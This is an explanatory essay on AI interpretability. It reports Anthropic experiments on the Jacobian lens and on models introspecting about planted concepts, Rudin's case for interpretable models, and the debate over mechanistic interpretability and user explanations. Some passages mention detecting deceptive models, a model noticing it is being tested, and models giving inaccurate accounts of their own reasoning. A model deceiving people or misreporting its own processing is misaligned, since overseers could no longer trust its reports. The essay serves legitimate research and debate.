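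The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

In other cases, the obvious explanation may be nearly right. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with some shortcut reasoning. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. "Because Dallas is in Texas" would therefore have been a usable and largely faithful explanation of the original answer.

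### Which internal states a model can put into words

"Texas" is a word and "a sum somewhere near 92" is not, which may be part of the reason why one step is easier to report than the other. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed a method for finding the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. Their *Jacobian lens* starts from a calculation for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final ⁄ ∂h

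Here *h* is the list of activations at one position in that layer, and *h*_final is the final layer's activations at the same position or a later one. J measures how a small change in *h* affects *h*_final, averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts. To interpret *h*, the researchers multiply it by J and score every token in the vocabulary as if the result came from the final layer. The highest-scoring tokens show which words *h* tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the word the model is about to write in a particular context.

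For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced only the activation's "spider" component with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

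Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can reproduce. When they extracted the model's whole representation of a concept, the J-space typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping only the J-space part of the representations put the new item among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. Some link between the J-space and what the model reports is unsurprising, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The spider experiment is more informative because the swapped word never appears in the output.

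A model can also use information that is absent from the J-space. Claude broke lines of text at the right width even though no character count appeared in the lens. In one passage, the researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, and the line break stayed where it was. When they asked Claude for the length of the line, number words appeared in the lens and it answered 46. With the same change applied, it answered 65. The pattern held across 11 passages. So Claude can report the count when asked, but its report depends on a representation that it did not need for breaking the line.

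In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Its answer and its continuation would normally agree without this artificial intervention, but the experiment shows that a model's report about a text and its handling of that text can depend on different internal states.

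Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a *global workspace*, the neuroscientific idea that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space, but the results are more mixed. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Scores on trivia questions without answer options fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and scores on questions with an unstated step dropped to almost nothing under the heaviest version of the removal.

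On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. If so, the chain of thought helped produce the answer, which is better evidence that it is tied to the mechanism than the fact that it came before the answer.

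The J-space can contain the intermediate results of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, in successively later layers. A model that reported these numbers would be giving its real steps, but not explaining how it added 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59 was wrong about how it did the addition.

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "a sum near 92" would at best appear as a scatter of numbers. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from many different thoughts. In the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and the researchers could not make sense of some later ones either. They do not know what causes information to enter the J-space. Although the readouts consist of ordinary words, it takes a specialist to interpret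 them.

### Asking a model about a planted concept

To check a model's report about itself, a researcher needs to know independently what is happening inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by planting concepts in Claude. To obtain the activations for "bread", for example, Lindsey would record them just before Claude responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to Claude's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

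A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, acknowledged an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something had pushed it towards bread.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. In many of the failures, the concept still influenced the reply. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections tended to make the concept dominate the reply or to garble it. When Lindsey asked only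 whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

Even the successful replies contained claims that nobody could check. For example, Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm that a concept had been injected and which one it was, but thinks such details may be made up.

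Later studies separate noticing an injection from identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or nowhere, and asked the model where it was. In three model families, they found one small group of attention heads (components of attention layers) that influenced whether the model reported a change, and another, in a later layer, that helped select the position.

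Training also affects whether a model reports an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open model from Google, before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The earlier version claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant gave no false alarms but noticed only 10.8% of moderate-strength injections. The researchers suspected that it had learned to deny having thoughts. When they removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The model both noticed the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. A chatbot's "no, I don't notice anything" may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

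Gurnee and colleagues connected these reports to the J-space. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that best passed J-space contents from one position to another, Claude's rate of reporting a planted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

None of these experiments required a model to explain an answer, and detecting a planted word is much simpler than describing how one adds two numbers. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what users want to know when they ask a chatbot why it wrote something. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude replied that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its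 reply was wrong, since Lindsey had chosen the word, and it depended on Claude's earlier internal state as well as on the text of the conversation.

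## Whether understanding the mechanism or giving usable reasons should come first

A film service can label a recommendation with a reason without anyone understanding its ranking model, and Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had actually added two numbers by a different method. Some people conclude that somebody should understand a system's mechanism before anyone relies on the reasons it gives. Others think that a person who has to live with an output needs a reason they can act on, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. Most people on either side would accept both if there were no trade-off. They disagree about which systems organisations should use until both are available, and which research deserves funding.

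### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues for mechanism first in high-stakes decisions such as bail, medical diagnosis and credit. Suppose an organisation decides with a black box and explains its decisions with a second, simpler model. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the second model always agrees with the black box, the organisation can decide with the second model and discard the black box.
2. If the two sometimes disagree, some of the explanations are wrong.
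3. Nobody can tell whether the explanation of a particular decision is one of the wrong ones, so nobody can trust it.
4. Without explanations they can trust, people can't know whether to trust the black box either.

Rudin gives the example of a second model that agrees with the original in 90% of cases. Even with that much agreement, the second model can be wrong about everyone who wants to know why they were refused. If a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, a second model that approves everyone agrees with the lender's model 90% of the time but gets all 100 refusals wrong.

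The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a related mathematical argument in a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg. The talk was about SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. An extended version adds terms for pairs of inputs, then for groups of three, and so on. To reproduce the model exactly, it needs terms for groups as large as the largest group of inputs that interact in the model. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, and if all 20 can interact, the full explanation may need 1,048,575 terms. Methods like SHAP therefore have useful guarantees for simple models, which hardly need explaining, but not for deep networks.

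The weak point is step 3, which assumes that nobody can check the explanation in the case at hand. But the woman with the rejected passport photograph took off her glasses, and the next picture passed. A lender can rerun its model with £270 less on the applicant's card. Such a check confirms one claim about one output, even if the explanation method is often wrong elsewhere, so the dilemma is strongest against reasons that nobody tests.

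### Whether a simple model does as well

The dilemma alone would not persuade a hospital to give up a black box that detected many more tumours than any readable model. Rudin therefore adds the factual claim that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on structured data, which means tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of debts.

Her best-known example compares COMPAS, the proprietary tool that American courts use, with a model of three rules. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules from data. They predict an arrest within two years for

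- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

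The comparison is limited evidence about complexity because, by Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company published it. The example does show that secrecy added no accuracy in Florida. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, and found no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on FICO's data.

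Readable models can also help people improve the data. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* (2023), Rudin recalled trying to predict which manholes in New York would catch fire or explode, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when the team interpreted the results, found errors in the data and tried again.

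Simplicity does not come free, however. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

cost = share of cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. Three rules that get 34% of cases wrong cost 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, while ten rules that get 30% wrong cost 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The algorithm picks the three rules although they make more mistakes. Whether a simple model matches a complicated one is therefore something to measure on each dataset. Rudin does offer a reason to expect it. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis, and several of her main examples come from projects in which she took part.

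Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's colleagues built networks that learn typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classify a new picture by how closely its parts resemble them. These resemblances are the actual basis of the decision, and the networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A bird-watcher can see which heads the network compared, but because the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, the pictures don't show why it found two heads alike.

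### From high-stakes tables to films and chatbots

Rudin considers turning the argument into a law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril took up the idea again in a November 2026 piece, quoted at length in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026). He restates the dilemma and says that explaining a black box is impossible by definition. He suggests that legislators could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He sees the obstacle as commercial, since nobody will pay for a few conditions that anyone could apply in their head. "Impossible by definition" is too strong, because a company could explain a secret three-rule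 model perfectly if it wanted to. His proposal, as quoted, also covers automated systems in general, whereas Rudin limits hers to certain high-stakes decisions and warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

Both proposals depend on a simple model that performs equally well, and recommenders may not have one. Readable neighbourhood methods often predict less well than embeddings do, and the film recommender that Klenitskiy and colleagues studied got worse as they allowed it fewer active features. Their experiment is only indirect evidence, because it simplified an existing model instead of training a simple one from scratch. It is also unclear what equal performance would mean, since a simple recommender might predict the next click less well but leave people just as satisfied. Few people would also consider choosing a film a high-stakes decision.

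No existing interpretable model can draft a letter, translate it and then answer questions about it as a chatbot can, so the proposed law would not restrict chatbots in general. It could still apply to particular uses of them. If a bank used a language model to score loan applicants, the fair comparison would be with an additive credit model, because the task is predicting default.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

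If nobody can replace a language model with a readable one, the remaining way to put the mechanism first is to study the existing model. Researchers call the attempt to work out a network's computation from its parts *mechanistic interpretability*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the case for it in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He observes that programmers write ordinary software line by line, while developers of language models only set the conditions under which a mechanism forms, so these developers struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. If the worry is that a model deceives people, asking it doesn't settle the matter, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

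Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan, which would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive. He bets strongly that this will be possible within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He also admits that much work remains. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, of which 30 million would be at most 3%. He thinks the practice of interpretability is too immature for governments to require it.

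This programme differs from Rudin's, and her dilemma counts against it. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the first, as is the replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition, and both approximations contain errors. The researchers respond by intervening in the original model, as they did with Claude's sum. Step 3 of the dilemma leaves out this kind of check, although the check covers only the parts the researchers tested. Amodei's scan would also help ordinary users mostly indirectly, as a bridge inspection helps people who never read the report.

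Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the next month in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard large networks as complex systems whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, the model could probably be far smaller. It would also leave out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

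This is close to Rudin's first step and has the same limit. It rules out a paragraph that captures the whole model, but not one that gives the main cause of a single answer. "Because Dallas is in Texas" is much shorter than a kilobyte, and the test of replacing Texas with California supported it. Amodei does not promise a paragraph either. A scan that detected deception could be useful even if it left most of the computation unexplained.

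Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Some saliency maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind took months to find the components behind a single task in a model called Chinchilla, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 the company's researchers gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after a simple baseline did better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". That was harsh even in May 2025, because Lindsey and colleagues had already traced addition and the Dallas example, though this work had improved understanding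 and not yet safety.

Their alternative, *representation engineering*, also involves looking inside the model. Researchers search for patterns spread over many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Researchers can use it to change a model's behaviour without learning how the model produces that behaviour, so it is more a tool for control than for interpretability as defined here.

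Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved partway towards the critics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a turn from reverse-engineering whole models towards narrower problems where researchers can measure progress. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its chain of thought, and inventing complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work at Anthropic on whether Claude notices that it is being tested, in which adding a pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda leads the DeepMind team, and Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that he now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda praises *probes*, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmful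 intent from a model's activations. He wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

Some people regret the change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, so demanding near-term practical results may exclude the most important work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that teams pursuing a measurable score tend to stop pursuing understanding. These are reasonable arguments for funding some basic research, but they don't give users or regulators reason to expect a full account of a chatbot's mechanism soon.

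A claim from October 2026 might improve the prospects for understanding the mechanism. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A project he led at OpenAI in 2023 had judged only about 2% of neurons readable. The new estimate comes from a preliminary audit. Nanda replied that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that the work does not significantly change the overall picture. Even if the estimate holds, knowing what each part responds to would only partly explain an answer, which depends on how a great many parts combine.

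### Answering the question people ask

People who put usable reasons first begin with what the person wants to know. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, found that people's why-questions are usually *contrastive*. Someone who asks "why this?" generally means "why this rather than that?", even if they don't say the second half. A man refused a loan wants to know why the bank didn't approve it, not everything that went into his score.

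A contrast changes which causes matter. In the invented film service, the user's embedding was (0.8, 0.2), and the two numbers stood for space adventure and courtroom drama. Film A was (0.9, 0.1), B was (0.2, 0.9) and C was (0.8, 0.4). To explain why A ranked above another film, an engineer can subtract the scores:

A rather than B: 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40

A rather than C: 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02

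A beat B because it has far more space adventure. A barely beat C, which has more courtroom drama, because this user watches much more space adventure. A's score is 0.74 in both comparisons, but the reasons it won are different. The example also partly supports the case for understanding the mechanism first. The engineer could put the reasons into words only because the numbers had names, and in real recommenders somebody usually has to interpret the embeddings before they can do that.

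*Counterfactual explanations* give people reasons without requiring anyone to understand the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Such an explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have produced the outcome the person wanted. A program can search for that change by running the model repeatedly, so the company can keep the model secret. The explanation is also contrastive, since it shows what separates a refusal from an approval.

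Rudin doubts that this is enough for high-stakes decisions, because there may be several such changes and the smallest one may not be the easiest. The man whom the invented lender refused was 0.16 points short. Suppose one standard deviation is £1,500 of card balance, five years at the same address or 1.5 recent applications for credit. Any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | In standard deviations | Points gained |
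|---|---|---|
| £270 less on his card | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Two more years at his address | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| One fewer recent application | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A program that looks for the smallest change would point him to the card. If he can't spare £270 but can wait for an old application to drop off his record, the last row would help him more. The lender doesn't know which change is easiest for him, and Rudin notes that the applicant may not know either until he tries. Showing several options would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

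Rudin's other objection is about information the model never received. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission, but wouldn't learn of it from being told that the defendant would have counted as low-risk with one fewer prior offence. Counterfactual explanations therefore suit an applicant who wants a different result better than a judge who has to combine a score with other evidence.

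### Seven aims that conflict

A reason can be usable for different purposes. Tintarev's lecture slides, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, list seven aims for explanations of recommendations, taken from a handbook chapter by Tintarev and Judith Masthoff. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example for a film |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "We compared this film with the last three you watched" |
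| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "You seem to like heists. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Increase confidence in the system | "People with your history usually enjoy our top pick" |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Clever, but slow for the first hour" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "The film everyone is talking about" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Like X1, but half as long" |
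| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "One for a rainy night" |

Only transparency is directly about the mechanism. Tintarev describes a transparent explanation as answering "How was this recommendation made?", while a persuasive one answers "Why must you buy this item?"

These two can conflict. Suppose the film service made C and adds 0.05 to the scores of its own films. C rises from 0.72 to 0.77 and overtakes A, at 0.74. The label "because you watched X1" would be true, since X1 contributes more to C's score than either of the other watched films, and it would also be good advertising. A transparent label would say that another film suits the user slightly better and that C came first because the service made it. Fewer people would probably watch C after reading that, so a service that earns more from its own films has a reason to prefer the first label.

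Explanations that satisfy people can also lead them to worse decisions. Tintarev reports a 2012 study with Masthoff in which some participants read film explanations tailored to their tastes, such as a warning that a film belonged to a genre they didn't want to see. Others read the film's genres and average rating, or only that it was not among the top 250 films on a well-known website. The tailored explanations left people more satisfied but made their decisions worse, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have chosen them.

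### False reasons and simplified ones

The main objection to putting usable reasons first is that a reason can be usable but false. If the chatbot in the phone-contract example just favours contracts without a set-up fee, its reason is still correct over one year. But a user who believes that it compares totals may rely on it again for a two-year contract and pay £36 too much, because the false account of the mechanism has misled them about when to trust the system.

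Defenders of usable reasons can reply that every useful explanation is a simplification. A complete account of a large network would be its weights and activations, which nobody can use. Doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters leave out most of what they know, and people are better off for it.

That reply justifies leaving things out, but not saying things that are false. Rudin shows that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A lender might use hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and show an applicant only one that applied, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". That single line states a sufficient cause of the decision. It may still disappoint the applicant if a second rule also applied, because fixing the first problem would not get them the loan.

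It also matters who decides what to leave out. In Hullman's account, von Luxburg distinguishes cases where both sides want an accurate explanation from cases where the company doesn't. A lender, for example, may not want applicants to learn how to barely qualify. Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the lender can choose one that is defensible but still hides what matters. A developer debugging their own model has no such motive. The case for accepting unexamined reasons is therefore weakest for ordinary users, who usually get their explanations from a company that is selling a product or defending a decision.

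Hullman mentions a more radical defence, that explanations have some value if they lead people to better decisions, however little they reveal about the model. She finds this a weak basis for a research programme. It does have the merit of being testable.

Most of the remaining disagreement depends on similar facts. If the reasons people receive usually name what caused the output, or if users can easily check them, there is less need to wait until someone understands the mechanism. Rudin's third step applies well beyond bail and credit if the reasons are often false and nobody notices. Amodei's case needs evidence that reading a model's activations reveals problems that testing its behaviour would miss, and the case for usable reasons needs evidence that explanations improve people's decisions, not only their opinion of the system. For any particular task, someone also has to find out how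 much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model.

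## The case that ordinary people need neither

Both sides of that dispute assume that ordinary users lose something when nobody understands a system's mechanism or gives them usable reasons. Several philosophers and computer scientists doubt this. Their arguments concern two claims that people often confuse. The first is that ordinary users need to understand a system well enough to follow the reasons for its outputs. The second is that they need somebody competent to understand it for them. Airline passengers don't need to know how a jet engine works, but few would board if no engineer knew. An argument can therefore refute the first claim without affecting the second.

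### Pursuing the ends directly

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan disputes that opaque algorithms pose a general "black box problem". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable.
2. In many cases, people want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination.
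3. They can often get those things without interpreting the algorithm.
4. Where possible, then, they should discuss and pursue the ends themselves.

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, on the grounds that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from the systems.

Suppose a regulator suspects a lender of discriminating against women. It picks 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good repayment records and finds that the lender's model approves 620 of the men and 540 of the women. The regulator can find this gap without looking inside the model, and can repeat the comparison after the lender changes the model. A list of the model's reasons might not have revealed the gap. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes an algorithm that recognises malignant moles better than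 dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour is not one of its reasons for classifying a mole as harmless, but researchers can find the disparity by measuring its accuracy for each group.

The first premise matters least. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) agree that researchers use the terms inconsistently, but they define them more carefully in response. They find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling but see no reason to give up on a definition.

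The third premise is more doubtful, because some ends depend on the affected person. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to act for themselves and to contest decisions. The man refused by the invented lender scored 1.34 and needed 1.5. Suppose one of the recent credit applications on his record was made by someone else with the same name. Removing it would raise his score by 0.40 to 1.74, above the limit. Neither the regulator's comparison nor an expert who fully understood the model would reveal this mistake, because only the man knows that he never made the application. To correct the record, he has to learn that recent applications counted against him.

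This is a good argument for the first claim, although it only shows that people need a usable reason, not knowledge of the mechanism. It applies best when an institution has made a decision about someone. By contrast, a person who dislikes a film suggestion has nothing to contest and can pick another.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque diagnostic systems to medicines:

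1. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. They can rely on these treatments because careful testing shows that they work.
3. Researchers can test an opaque system in the same way.
4. Doctors can therefore rely on a well-tested opaque system, and should not give up accuracy just to have one they can read.

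London adds that treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Choosing a less accurate model can also lead to deaths. If a black box detects 92% of tumours and a readable model detects 88%, a hospital that chooses the readable model will miss 40 more tumours in every 1,000 patients who have one. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

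One objection is that trials measure average performance. If a system is right in 95% of cases, a patient still can't tell whether hers is one of the other 5%. A doctor who saw the system's reasons might notice that it had relied on a smudge on the scan. But drug trials have the same limitation, and doctors deal with it by monitoring the patient. If they doubt the system's diagnosis, they can also order a biopsy without knowing how the system reached it.

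A case that London discusses provides a better reply. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate, a neural network, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it used asthma in its predictions.

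London answers that the network's prediction was right for patients who received the usual care. It would be a mistake to use it for a different task, and hospitals should use a system only for tasks on which somebody has tested it. The rule is sound, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ. The network would have looked excellent in tests on past records, but a doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would have become suspicious. The patients would probably not have caught the problem, so the case supports the second claim more than the first.

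Others question whether only the system's accuracy matters. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. Extra accuracy helps little if doctors ignore the system. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of doctors and systems working together. Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

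### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins thinks the demand for explainable AI is misdirected, because whether a decision needs explaining depends on the harm it could do, not on how it is reached. A child owes her parents an explanation for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. A bank's fraud detector may block a card by mistake, but the customer can confirm the purchase, so Robbins sees no reason to require an explanation.

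For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins argues:

1. The explanation is useful only if somebody can check that the system relied on acceptable considerations.
2. To check this, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. A programmer could then write those considerations into ordinary software.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary for any decision that needs an explanation.

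The trouble is in the third step. A lender may know that card balances, years at an address and recent applications are acceptable considerations but still need data to find their weights, such as 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. People can also recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. A loan officer who had never considered applicants' height would still object to "the applicant is short" as a reason. And organisations don't have to choose between machine learning and rules they can inspect, because some algorithms learn readable rules from data. Rudin used one to find three rules for predicting arrests.

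Robbins grants that an explanation can reveal a consideration nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic system relied on an unusual eye colour, doctors could investigate whether eye colour really indicated the disease and, if it did, program that rule into ordinary software. This might work for one striking clue, but less well for thousands of weak ones when the importance of each depends on the others.

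The argument about low-risk uses is easier to accept, though the risks are not always obvious. Robbins describes an algorithm that listens to emergency calls and detects cardiac arrests about 30 seconds faster than human operators, with 93% accuracy compared with their 73%. He says it can't cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. In a footnote he acknowledges the concern that operators may come to rely on the alerts and miss a cardiac arrest they would once have recognised. If so, someone could die when the algorithm fails to give an alert, although an explanation of the alerts would not necessarily prevent that.

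Robbins agrees that some people need explanations, but he thinks their purpose is to let the person using a system accept or overrule its decision. A heat map of a brain scan may help a physician do this but would probably mean nothing to the patient. An applicant who learns that a lender objected to their debt-to-income ratio can't easily judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins therefore mostly rejects the first claim and accepts the second for harmful decisions. He allows that people may sometimes deserve explanations for other purposes, such as correcting an error.

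### The double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people expect more transparency from algorithms than they could ever get from other people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises their argument before attacking it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
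2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

The first premise rests on evidence that the reasons people give for their decisions often don't match how they actually decided. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that algorithms still bother people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide (reported in Young, 2022).

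Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic decisions explained in much the way we explain human ones, rather than by a system's "architectural innards". They draw on Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals. For example, "The committee thought she lacked experience" explains a rejected job application without mentioning anyone's neurons. Their argument therefore opposes the demand for interpretability but supports explainability. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that such an explanation will often be enough if it tracks the system's behaviour, but that some situations call for a deeper one.

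Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think that algorithms sometimes need to meet a higher standard than people. One of their reasons concerns malfunctions. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road. "It believed there was a pedestrian" may be a good explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that the camera mistakes a certain kind of reflection for a person. Whoever repairs the fault has to know how the car's software works, but the passenger doesn't.

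Hill disputes the second premise. Human thinking is opaque, Hill argues, but it evolved slowly and is similar across people, so people know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. They may discriminate in ways no human would and hide it behind reasonable-sounding explanations. Hill also mentions the fear that an advanced system might destroy humanity while following its instructions. For Hill, the higher standard is justified because opaque AI is less stable, uniform and safe than opaque humans. This seems right for large, frequently updated models but is less convincing for a credit model that a bank has left unchanged for ten years, which may be more predictable than the bank's loan officers.

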